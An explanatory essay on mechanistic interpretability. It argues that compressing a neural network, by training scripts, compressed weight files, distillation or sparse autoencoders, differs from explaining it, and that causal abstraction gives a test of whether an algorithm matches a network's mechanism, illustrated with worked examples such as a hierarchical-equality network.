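# Causal abstraction and the difference between explaining a neural network and compressing it

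## Short descriptions of a network and the question they leave open

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long table of numbers called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are right. Anyone with the finished file can look up every weight and follow every multiplication. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about the network. But knowing them rarely lets anyone understand how the network does its job. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that understanding, usually by looking for an algorithm that people can follow and that the network can fairly be said to carry out.

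Causal abstraction is a proposed test of whether an algorithm explains a neural network. An algorithm passes when its parts correspond to parts of the network, so that changing corresponding parts has corresponding effects. An older idea is that to explain something is to find a short description of it. The two ideas often lead to the same algorithm, but not always, because a network can have short descriptions that reproduce everything it does without making its workings any clearer.

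### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is made of layers of neurons. While the network processes an input, each neuron holds one number, its activation. The network computes this number by multiplying the previous layer's activations by weights, adding up the products and applying a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, treat the network as a chain of functions, each of which takes one layer's activations and returns the next layer's.

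*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of a network small enough to run by hand. The network has four inputs (x1 to x4), two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

- The first hidden layer holds ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3). Call the sum of the first two numbers *a* and the sum of the last two *b*.
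- The second hidden layer holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), *a* and *b*.
- The output is ReLU of the first two of these minus 0.99 times each of the other two. (The published weights have +0.99 here, which gives wrong answers. The network works with −0.99.)

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 0.01. On (1, 0, 0, 1), the hidden layers are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the output is 0 because ReLU turns the sum of −1.98 into 0. An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The yes-or-no question is stated further down.

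### Bits, variables and interventions

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. A shopper who wants 36 eggs can write "egg" 36 times, which takes 108 letters, or "36 eggs", which takes seven characters. At eight bits per character, the first list takes 864 bits and the second takes 56, though both mean the same thing. The language has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise anyone could declare that the letter "x" stands for the whole list. When the language is a programming language, the length of the shortest program that produces the data is called Kolmogorov complexity. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) uses this definition. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) applies the same idea to networks, defining a network's description length as the length of the shortest string of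 symbols, in a fixed alphabet, from which someone could rebuild exactly that network.

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. On a restaurant bill, for example, the food comes to 40 euros, the tip is a tenth of the food, and the total is food plus tip, so 44. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets everything after it run as usual. Setting the tip to 10 raises the total to 50 but leaves the food at 40, because the food comes before the tip. At a second restaurant, the till multiplies the food by 1.1. It charges the same total as the first for every meal, so the totals alone can't show that it has no tip to set.

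The same thing happens with networks. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a hypothetical network that adds three numbers perfectly. A researcher suspects that it adds the first two before adding the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the suspected intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the 4 with that 9 while running the first input should change the output to 14. The researcher then runs the real network on the first input, but sets the suspected neuron to the value it had on the second. An output of 14 is a piece of evidence that the neuron holds the intermediate sum. A record of correct additions, however long, could not supply that evidence, because a network that adds the last two numbers first would have the same record.

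### Three descriptions that leave the mechanism out

A training script is one short description of a network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. With the source of the training data and the random seed (the number from which a computer derives all its "random" choices), the script should regenerate those weights exactly.

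For large models that "should" has been hard to make good, and the reason is rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only two significant digits. Then 100 + 4 + 4 gives 100 when it works from left to right, and 110 when it adds the fours first. Different chips add in different orders, so the same recipe normally ends in slightly different weights. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), small networks trained twice on the same hardware did come out identical to the last bit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, got much further, with a language model of 1.61 billion weights. They fixed the order of every sum and of the training text, and computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Anyone can now replay any single step of the training on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit.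 (Replaying the whole run on one such machine is not feasible, so they split the checking among many people.)

The training data count towards the length of such a description, and a language model's training text is very long. The clearer cases of a short description are those where a rule generates the data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned by playing against itself, so the script, the rules of the game and the seed would fully describe a repeatable run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the source of the information in AlphaZero's weights surprisingly tricky to pin down. By the standard measures, deterministic processing cannot meaningfully increase information content, so the weights contain hardly more information than the script did.

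In principle, a reader can use the script to predict the network's output for any input, by rerunning the training to obtain the weights and then running the network. The script also helps with changes to the training recipe, and Lillicrap and Kording think it is more useful for this than the weights are. But it doesn't describe any step between the picture and the label. They wrote in 2019 that even with the full script and all the weights, "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". Researchers have since found parts of the mechanism in some networks, by experimenting on trained networks rather than by reading training scripts more closely.

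A compressed weight file is in some ways a clearer case. The usual format spends 16 bits on each weight: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (roughly, how large the number is) and seven for the digits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the language models they examined, and that a few of those account for most weights. An exponent therefore carries only about 2.6 bits of information but takes up eight. They gave frequent exponents short codes and rare ones long codes, which cut the memory needed to run Meta's Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes and left every output unchanged. Coding weights one at a time cannot do much better, since *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) puts the redundancy in this format at 4 to 5 bits out of 16. The compressed file and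 its decompressor together form a program that regenerates the original, so, as *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) notes, their combined size is an upper limit on the network's description length.

The reader can again predict every output by unpacking the file and running the network, but learns nothing about the mechanism. The regularity that saved those 260 gigabytes is not the one that makes the network work. If all the compressed weights were shuffled at random, the file would compress just as well, because the code lengths depend only on how often each exponent occurs, yet the network would produce garbage.

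The remaining case, distillation, is inexact. Engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student is trained only on those outputs and has to learn its own way of doing the task, a limit that *Circuit Distillation* (2025) aims to remove. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) examined the mechanisms that students learn. Their main pair was GPT2, a language model with 12 layers and 124 million weights, and its student DistilGPT2, with 6 layers and 82 million weights. The task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through filler text ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2 ..."). They disabled one component at a time and measured how much the right answer's lead over a wrong one shrank.

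Many of the teacher's components had counterparts in the student, but the student had merged two of the teacher's processing blocks into one and lacked the component that detects repeated items. The student also relied more on the component that detects numerals. Disabling it reduced the teacher's lead by 33% and the student's by 88%. Using the student to predict how damage affects the teacher would therefore give badly wrong answers.

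Haskins and Adams also devised a score for internal similarity, and found that it did not simply follow similarity of output. On the number task, BERT and its student DistilBERT had more similar outputs than the GPT2 pair but a lower score (0.89 against 0.95). This result deserves less weight than the damage experiment, because DistilBERT on average preferred the wrong answer on this task. The scores also span a narrow range, since even GPT2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, score 0.77.

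A student therefore lets a reader predict roughly what the teacher will output, at least on inputs like those the student was trained on. It doesn't show how the teacher computes that output, and since the student is also a network, its own computation needs explaining too. Shrinking the student further doesn't seem to help. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks for ImageNet, a standard photo-classification test, could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people cannot understand even these small versions in any meaningful sense.

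### Hierarchical equality

The puzzle is easier to see on a simple task. Given four items, the task is to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. For A, A, B, B the answer is yes, because both statements are true. For A, B, C, D it is also yes, because both are false. For A, B, C, C it is no, because only the second is true. These examples come from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which describes a three-layer network trained on the task, with each item represented by a random list of numbers.

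The task, called hierarchical equality, comes from psychology, where David Premack introduced a version in 1983. It became a test of abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees pass, while pigeons and several other species have not. The obvious method is to compare the two items in the first pair, then the two in the second pair, and then the two results. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) describes a network with this method built in, which uses one trained equality component three times. A network that has learned the whole task by itself may not use this method, and inspecting its weights does not establish whether it does.

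If the items can only be 0 or 1, counting the ones is a shortcut for telling whether a pair is equal. An equal pair contains zero or two ones, and an unequal pair contains exactly one.

| First pair | Second pair | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0, 2 or 4 | yes |
| unequal | unequal | 2 | yes |
| equal | unequal | 1 or 3 | no |
| unequal | equal | 1 or 3 | no |

The rule "the number of ones is even" gives the right answer on all 16 possible inputs, in fewer words. But it works only when every input value is 0 or 1. If three shapes are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the input 0, 2, 1, 1 has two ones, so the rule gives yes when the correct answer is no.

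The parity rule predicts every output of the small network from earlier, which solves the 0/1 version, but it looks wrong as an account of how the network works. No part of the network counts ones, and the first two neurons of its first hidden layer are both zero exactly when the first two items are equal. This is easy to see in a network with eight hidden neurons and hand-chosen weights, but usually not in a trained network.

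Even the claim that the parity rule is shorter depends on the language. Suppose the only available operation is to test whether two values are equal, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise method needs three operations. The parity rule also needs three, comparing the first two items, then the result with the third item, then that result with the fourth. Both methods give the same 16 answers, but only the pairwise one computes whether the last two items are equal. The parity rule is therefore shorter in English but not in this language, and neither comparison depends on which network is being studied.

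### The question and four answers

What, if anything, must be added to a short description of a network to make it an explanation, and is causal matching what's needed? One answer is that the right kind of brevity is enough. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) comes close to this view, holding that an algorithm is a succinct and intelligible description, which a complete list of a network's weights is not. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues also require faithfulness, meaning that the algorithm's variables must correspond to parts of the network so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Sutter and colleagues object that if this correspondence is unrestricted, every network matches every algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues reply that a match is explanatory when it helps predict what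 the network will do in untested cases.

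## The view that explaining is compressing

The case for brevity starts from how people understand things. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, describes a fellow graduate student who memorized a long logic proof so that he could write faster in an exam. Forgetting even one trivial line in the middle would have left him stuck. An experienced logician remembers far less: the rules of the system, the plan of the proof and some general methods. From these she can rebuild the whole proof and prove other things too.

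Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding something is the ability to generate useful information about it from a short, accurate description. One person understands it better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information from a shorter, accurate description. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, a logic examiner wouldn't count a textbook's typeface as useful information about the book.

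To measure length, Wilkenfeld borrows the two-part minimum description length score from statistics. It adds the bits needed to state a general rule to the bits needed to correct whatever the rule gets wrong:

L(data) = L(rule) + L(data | rule)

Suppose 1,000 digits alternate between 0 and 1, with ten exceptions. Listing every digit takes 1,000 bits. The rule "alternate, starting with 0" might take 100 bits, and each exception takes about 10 more, enough to pick out one position among 1,000. The total is about 200 bits. A rule that also covered the exceptions would probably take more than 200 bits.

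Short descriptions also guard against mistaking noise for pattern. If 22 measurements lie roughly along a parabola, a tenth-degree polynomial can fit them more closely, but it will also fit the measurement errors and predict the next point badly. Wilkenfeld accepts that the tenth-degree polynomial may still give more understanding to someone who cares only about those 22 points.

Some ways of saving bits don't help anyone understand. Wilkenfeld answers that understanding belongs to persons, so the only compressions that count are those a person can unpack in their head. Someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program understands very little. This rules out compressed weight files and training scripts, which a computer unpacks. But it doesn't rule out the parity rule for the small equality network, which anyone can apply in their head. To exclude that rule, Wilkenfeld would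 have to say that the context calls for information about the network's intermediate steps, which the parity rule gets wrong. That seems right, but it relies on a demand for the right kind of information rather than on brevity.

A commentator raised a similar worry, that the account relied entirely on usefulness. Wilkenfeld replied that understanding has to carry over to new cases, and that a person who can derive many new results from what they know understands more than a person who can derive only one. The amount a person can derive relative to the amount they have to store therefore also matters.

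### Brevity as one requirement among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this idea to neural networks. A network that handles unfamiliar inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and they argue that these regularities leave structure inside the network for an explanation to reveal. Regularities also make compression possible, so a good explanation will be compressed. They don't think every compression is a good explanation, and give the counterexample of a zip file, which offers no obvious gain in understanding over the original.

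They therefore require an explanation to concern the network itself and not the software around it. It must also refer to things that are really there, make predictions that could turn out false, and be causal-mechanistic, tracing an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. A correlation doesn't meet this last condition. Ice cream sales and shark attacks, for example, both go up with the temperature, but neither causes the other.

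Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's own, which they define as a close match between the explanation's intermediate values and the activations at each layer. The parity rule is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the small equality network.

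*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by the same two authors, uses brevity to compare explanations that already meet these conditions. It counts simplicity among the most important virtues for comparing them, along with success on new data and resistance to being patched whenever a prediction fails. It also notes that interpretability has no settled measure of simplicity. One can count the entities in an explanation, count its bits, or measure the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently.

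### Scoring sparse autoencoders in bits

For sparse autoencoders, counting entities and counting bits give different rankings. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a fixed pattern of activations that researchers hope stands for one recognisable concept. They usually train the autoencoder to use as few features as possible at a time.

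Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count bits instead. They imagine someone sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the autoencoder's dictionary of features once, and then, for each token (a word or piece of a word), which features are active and how strongly. The friend adds up the features in those amounts and recovers the activations with some error. Among autoencoders with the same error, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits.

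Picking one entry from a dictionary of D features takes log₂ D bits. If each feature's strength takes another 7 bits, a token with L active features takes at most about L × (7 + log₂ D) bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this formula to an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 and compared the autoencoder with two extremes: sending the raw activations, and using a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text.

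| What the sender transmits for one token | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| 65 features out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One entry for the whole text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The published figure for the last row is 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them as the formula does. The autoencoder needs the fewest bits with either figure, but the comparison favors it because it recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods recover all of it.

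The table leaves out the size of the dictionary. With 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each, at eight bits per number, the autoencoder's dictionary takes about 154 million bits. The sender transmits it only once and saves nearly 4,000 bits on every token, so the savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 39,000 tokens. The dictionary with an entry for every text would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, but anyone who judged autoencoders only by how few features they use at a time would have to prefer it, because it uses only one.

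The same disagreement appears on a smaller scale. Suppose half of all texts are in French, half are about food, and the two are independent. An autoencoder could have one feature for French and one for food. Or it could have three: French but not food, food but not French, and both. An average of 1 feature is active per text with two features and 0.75 with three, so the three-feature version is sparser. But if the sender encodes each feature separately, two features take 2 bits per text and three take 2.43. The three-feature version is shorter only when the two properties usually occur together, and then a separate concept for the combination makes some sense.

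Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared versions with equal error. Small dictionaries contained dots and fragments, and very large ones contained nearly complete digits, as if the autoencoder had memorised examples. The dictionary with the shortest total description contained pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This supports the compression view, since most people would have chosen strokes too. However, the autoencoders encoded the images themselves and not the activations of a network processing them, so the experiment could not test whether the shortest description captures a network's mechanism.

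Besides brevity, the paper requires that a reader can understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations, a property it calls independent additivity. If the meaning of every feature depended on which others were active, the reader would have to learn an unmanageable number of combinations, even if the code used few bits.

### Short proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured understanding by how much work it saves. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network used in current language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

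The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, requires no understanding and takes an enormous number of steps. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no steps and is useless. Understanding is what makes it possible to write a much shorter proof than the first that still guarantees a useful bound on the accuracy.

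To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do the task. Each network has an attention mechanism that sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, so the largest usually dominates. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

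This allows several shortcuts. Because the network combines its inputs by weighted averaging, one can show that if it is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in them, it is also right on the more mixed ones. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so shorter proofs can also treat all the clearly smaller numbers together as a single worst case.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
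|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring which quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how much information about the network's workings the proof uses. Both proofs take about 2 million operations, but the one that uses more of this information guarantees twice as much.

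A wrong explanation doesn't help, because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues checked this with proofs that treat the attention mechanism as if it responded to size alone. Across the 151 networks, the guarantee tended to be tighter where this assumption was more accurate, although the proofs were equally long.

This version of the compression view deals best with short descriptions that explain nothing. Unpacking a weight file or rerunning a training script only yields the weights, which the proof already starts from. But so far the method works only on very simple networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices separately, each error was small, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which reduced the guarantee to nothing. They suspect that in many cases there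 is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. *Evaluating Explanations* lists extending the method to much larger models as an open problem. Gross and colleagues also report no qualitatively new insights from the proofs.

### Short explanations made of parts

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) want explanations that are as short as possible, are faithful to the network's internal computation, and consist of parts that can be described separately. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments of its own.

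Gauderis and colleagues start from the two-part score but change how it treats errors. In ordinary statistics the data are noisy, so it makes sense to accept a few errors to get a shorter rule. A network's function is known exactly, so they first set a limit on the error and then look for the shortest explanation within it. They apply the limit to each part, so a reader must be able to reconstruct what a part does from its description. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is brief and true, but it fails this requirement because nobody could rebuild the component from it.

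The length of an explanation also has two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect, which a computer can calculate. The second is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts people have, which depends on the reader. Suppose a researcher rewrites a network in a form that saves 500 bits on parts and connections, but the new parts take 700 more bits to explain. The explanation is then 200 bits longer. Under the paper's parsimony criterion, a more compact rewriting improves an explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds in interpretation.

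Only the first of these is easy to calculate, so Gauderis and colleagues would like to use it in place of the total. They show that this works if the coding language gives short codes to the forms people find easiest to interpret, but they don't show that networks have such forms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, though they offer no argument for it. If the conjecture is false, the theorems of Gauderis and colleagues still hold, but their method is much less useful.

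### The flagpole and its shadow

A standard objection in the philosophy of science uses a flagpole and its shadow to argue that explanation has a direction. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the length. In a table of poles and shadows, either column could be deleted and recovered from the other, saving about the same number of bits, so compression doesn't distinguish what explains from what is explained. But the pole explains the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain the pole. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, while stretching the shadow with a second object leaves the pole as it was.

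A network can also contain a neuron that predicts its output without affecting it. Suppose a neuron always holds a copy of the network's answer, but no later part of the network uses that value. The rule "the output is whatever this neuron holds" is very short and correct on every input, but setting the neuron to another value would leave the output unchanged.

Wilkenfeld discusses a variant by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which someone builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will reach a certain spot. The shadow then seems to explain the tower. Wilkenfeld doesn't rely much on this case, because the builder's intention came before the tower and can count as its cause. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand is a better example, because in some contexts the main thing to understand about it is that it started the First World War, which was an effect of the assassination.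 Mathematics also provides understanding, and it doesn't involve causes.

Wilkenfeld treats knowledge of causes as one kind of useful information among others. If someone asks why an event happened and means what caused it, only information about causes answers the question. This may be enough to defend a general theory of understanding. But anyone who asks how a network produces its output is asking about causes, so even on Wilkenfeld's view, an answer must include them.

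Defenders can also add the results of experiments on poles and shadows to the table that the description has to cover. The rule that derives the pole from the shadow then wrongly predicts that stretching the shadow will raise the pole. Correcting each such mistake takes extra bits, so the rule that derives the shadow from the pole becomes shorter overall. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by letting researchers measure an explanation's error on interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. Choosing the shorter rule can then identify the right direction, but only because someone has done the experiments.

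### Simplified stand-ins on new data

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ) { }, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open. The trained networks did this almost perfectly, even for arrangements not seen in training. When the nesting was deeper than in training, their accuracy fell to about 75%.

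The researchers then simplified the part of the second layer that selects which earlier bracket to attend to. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost all correct. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at some depths just beyond the training range where the original did well. The simplified networks kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for the harder cases.

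Another simplification made the network attend only to the bracket with the highest score. This version closely matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer networks that predicted the next character in Java programs. They simplified one attention component at a time and counted how often the network's correct predictions stayed the same. The simplified versions agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The biggest effect came from simplifying a component that helps to copy words from earlier in the program. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the unfamiliar languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap. All these networks were tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over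 to larger ones.

A short rule often predicts the world better than a long one because it ignores noise in the data. This argument has a gap when the thing to be explained is a network, because the network's mistakes are part of the data. The simplified version that beat the original at matching brackets avoids mistakes the original makes, so it is a worse description of the original.

One reply is to build the simplification from a wider range of inputs. Friedman and colleagues expect that this would help in some cases, for instance if the sample included more deeply nested brackets. But a feature can matter greatly for unfamiliar inputs and still account for little of the variation in the activations, and a method that keeps only the largest sources of variation will discard it. Compact proofs avoid this problem because their guarantees cover every possible input, but those guarantees are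 very loose and so far limited to simple tasks.

### The same outputs by another route

A replacement can also match a network on every input tested and still work differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with the same result. The concern is with replacements such as transcoders, which are wide layers trained to reproduce the output of one of a network's layers while using only a few features at a time. Researchers put a transcoder in place of the original layer and trace the computation through its features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. But the computation they trace may not be the one the original layer performs.

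*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a case where compressing a network would not explain it. A cross-layer transcoder can send a feature's effects directly to several later layers. The researchers tested such transcoders on a toy model that computes with true and false values and whose mechanism they knew, and found that the transcoders could turn chains of several steps into sums of single steps. For example, if A switches on B and B switches on the output, the replacement might connect A directly to the output. The replacement would agree with the original model on every ordinary input. But if a researcher switched B off by hand, the original would lose its output while the replacement would keep it.

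One reply is to compress the internal activations as well as the outputs, as explanatory faithfulness seems to require. This excludes the parity rule but may not exclude the shortcut, because a replacement could give B the right value on every ordinary input and then not use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation must match the network's causal structure at each stage, but their definition is weaker because it compares only values.

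The account by Gauderis and colleagues has a similar gap. Its strict form requires a rewritten network to preserve what each original part does. For practical use, they only limit how much the overall outputs may differ, and the shortcut from A to the output would meet this looser requirement.

Researchers also have to decide which internal facts matter. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler method, which keeps only a few of the layer's own neurons and corrects their combined output with a trained linear map. In the language model Gemma 3 4B, this method preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but it reproduced the layer's activations less well. Some of what transcoders capture therefore makes no difference to the model's behaviour. Which method is better depends on whether the goal is to compress the activations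 or the behaviour.

Including interventions in the data would expose the shortcut, since the replacement gives the wrong output when someone switches B off. But to run that experiment, a researcher has to know which part of the network corresponds to B, and a description's length doesn't show which part that is. In Gauderis and colleagues' view, researchers can use compression to find candidate parts and algorithms, and causal abstraction to test whether they match the network.

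## The view that explaining is matching causal structure

Switching off part of a network shows what the output would have been if that part had behaved differently. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues treat such what-if questions as central to explanation. They follow the philosopher James Woodward, who held that explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it, so that one can say how the outcome would change if its causes changed. By this standard, an algorithm explains a network when we can use it to predict correctly what would happen if the network's intermediate steps, as well as its inputs, were changed.

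Philosophers of neuroscience had already proposed a similar requirement. In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a mathematical model of the brain explains only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of a mechanism and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. Neuroscientists can seldom test this thoroughly because they can't set every neuron to a value they choose. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*, however, that researchers can measure and change every neuron in an artificial network with perfect precision, so claims about its structure can face stricter tests than claims about brains, economies or the weather.

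Without such tests, researchers risk telling what Geiger and colleagues call just-so stories, which may fit a network's behaviour but have nothing to do with its workings. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A network adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its three hidden neurons hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and its output is a copy of the second neuron. A researcher who records these neurons will always find x + y in the first and z in the third, and may conclude that the network adds x and y and then adds z. On the input 1, 2, 3, the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3. If the researcher were right, setting the first neuron to 9, its value on the input 4, 5, 6, would change the output from 6 to 12. But the output stays at 6, because it doesn't depend on that neuron.

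### Two routes to the same result

In causal abstraction, the network with all its neurons is the low-level model, and the algorithm proposed to explain it is the high-level model. The formal definitions of a match between them come from work on causal models in general. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when a coarse model and a detailed one can both accurately describe the same system.

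Rubenstein and colleagues give total cholesterol as an example of a failure. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the risk, and others found that raising it reduced the risk. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. On the medical view they cite, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on the heart, and a model that contains only the total can't correctly describe how diets affect it.

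For the coarse model to be right, two routes have to lead to the same result. One can intervene on the low-level model, let it run, and then summarise its state in high-level terms. Or one can restate the intervention itself in high-level terms and run the high-level model instead. If both routes end in the same state for every intervention under consideration, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one. Let τ be the function that summarises states, ω the function that restates interventions, and Run(M, i) the state of model M after intervention i. The condition for a low-level model L and a high-level model H is then:

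τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω covers

Rubenstein and colleagues state the condition in terms of probabilities because their models include chance, but for a neural network it can be stated without them. They also require ω to respect inclusion. If one intervention sets everything that another sets and more, the same must hold for their high-level versions.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only the advertisements, each group's total vote and the winner. It can agree with the detailed model as long as people intervene only on the advertisements. But making voter 3 vote yes has no clear high-level counterpart, since the total for that voter's group could still be anything from 1 to 33.

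Beckers and Halpern think exact transformation is too permissive. A modeller can choose ω separately from τ, so a clever choice of ω or a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between the two models. They let τ determine ω instead. Constructive abstraction, the definition they expect to be most useful, also restricts τ, which must sort the low-level variables into clusters that don't overlap and turn each cluster into one high-level variable. Zennaro (2022) notes in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* that exact transformations can split one low-level variable among several high-level ones, or include a high-level variable with no low-level counterpart.

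Each high-level variable X has a cluster Π(X) of low-level variables and a function π that turns the cluster's values into a value of X. Low-level variables with no high-level counterpart go into a leftover cluster. These choices determine τ and ω, and H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) states explicitly that every intervention on the high-level model must have a low-level counterpart. In the election, setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting the group's total, but setting voter 3 alone doesn't correspond to any high-level intervention.

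Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that any such clustering amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging some of their values. Their example of merging values is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, because this suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. "Red" is a better answer, and it also takes less information to specify. Causal matching and brevity both favor "red", but only causal matching gives a reason to drop the shade, namely that it doesn't affect whether the bird pecks.

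### The small network, checked by hand

The small equality network described earlier is simple enough to check completely. Its output is ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b), where *a* is the sum of the first two neurons in the first hidden layer and *b* is the sum of the last two. An output of 0 means "yes".

The high-level model has two intermediate variables, B1 and B2. B1 is 1 if x1 = x2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for x3 and x4. The model outputs "yes" if B1 = B2. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues pair B1 with the first two hidden neurons and B2 with the last two. The function π for each variable gives 1 if its two neurons have equal values and 0 otherwise. They put the second hidden layer in the leftover cluster.

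With inputs of 0 and 1, *a* is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it isn't, and *b* does the same for the second pair. This leaves four cases, which also show where the published sign of the last weights goes wrong:

| a | b | Correct answer | Output with −0.99 | Output with the printed +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0.01 | 1.99 |
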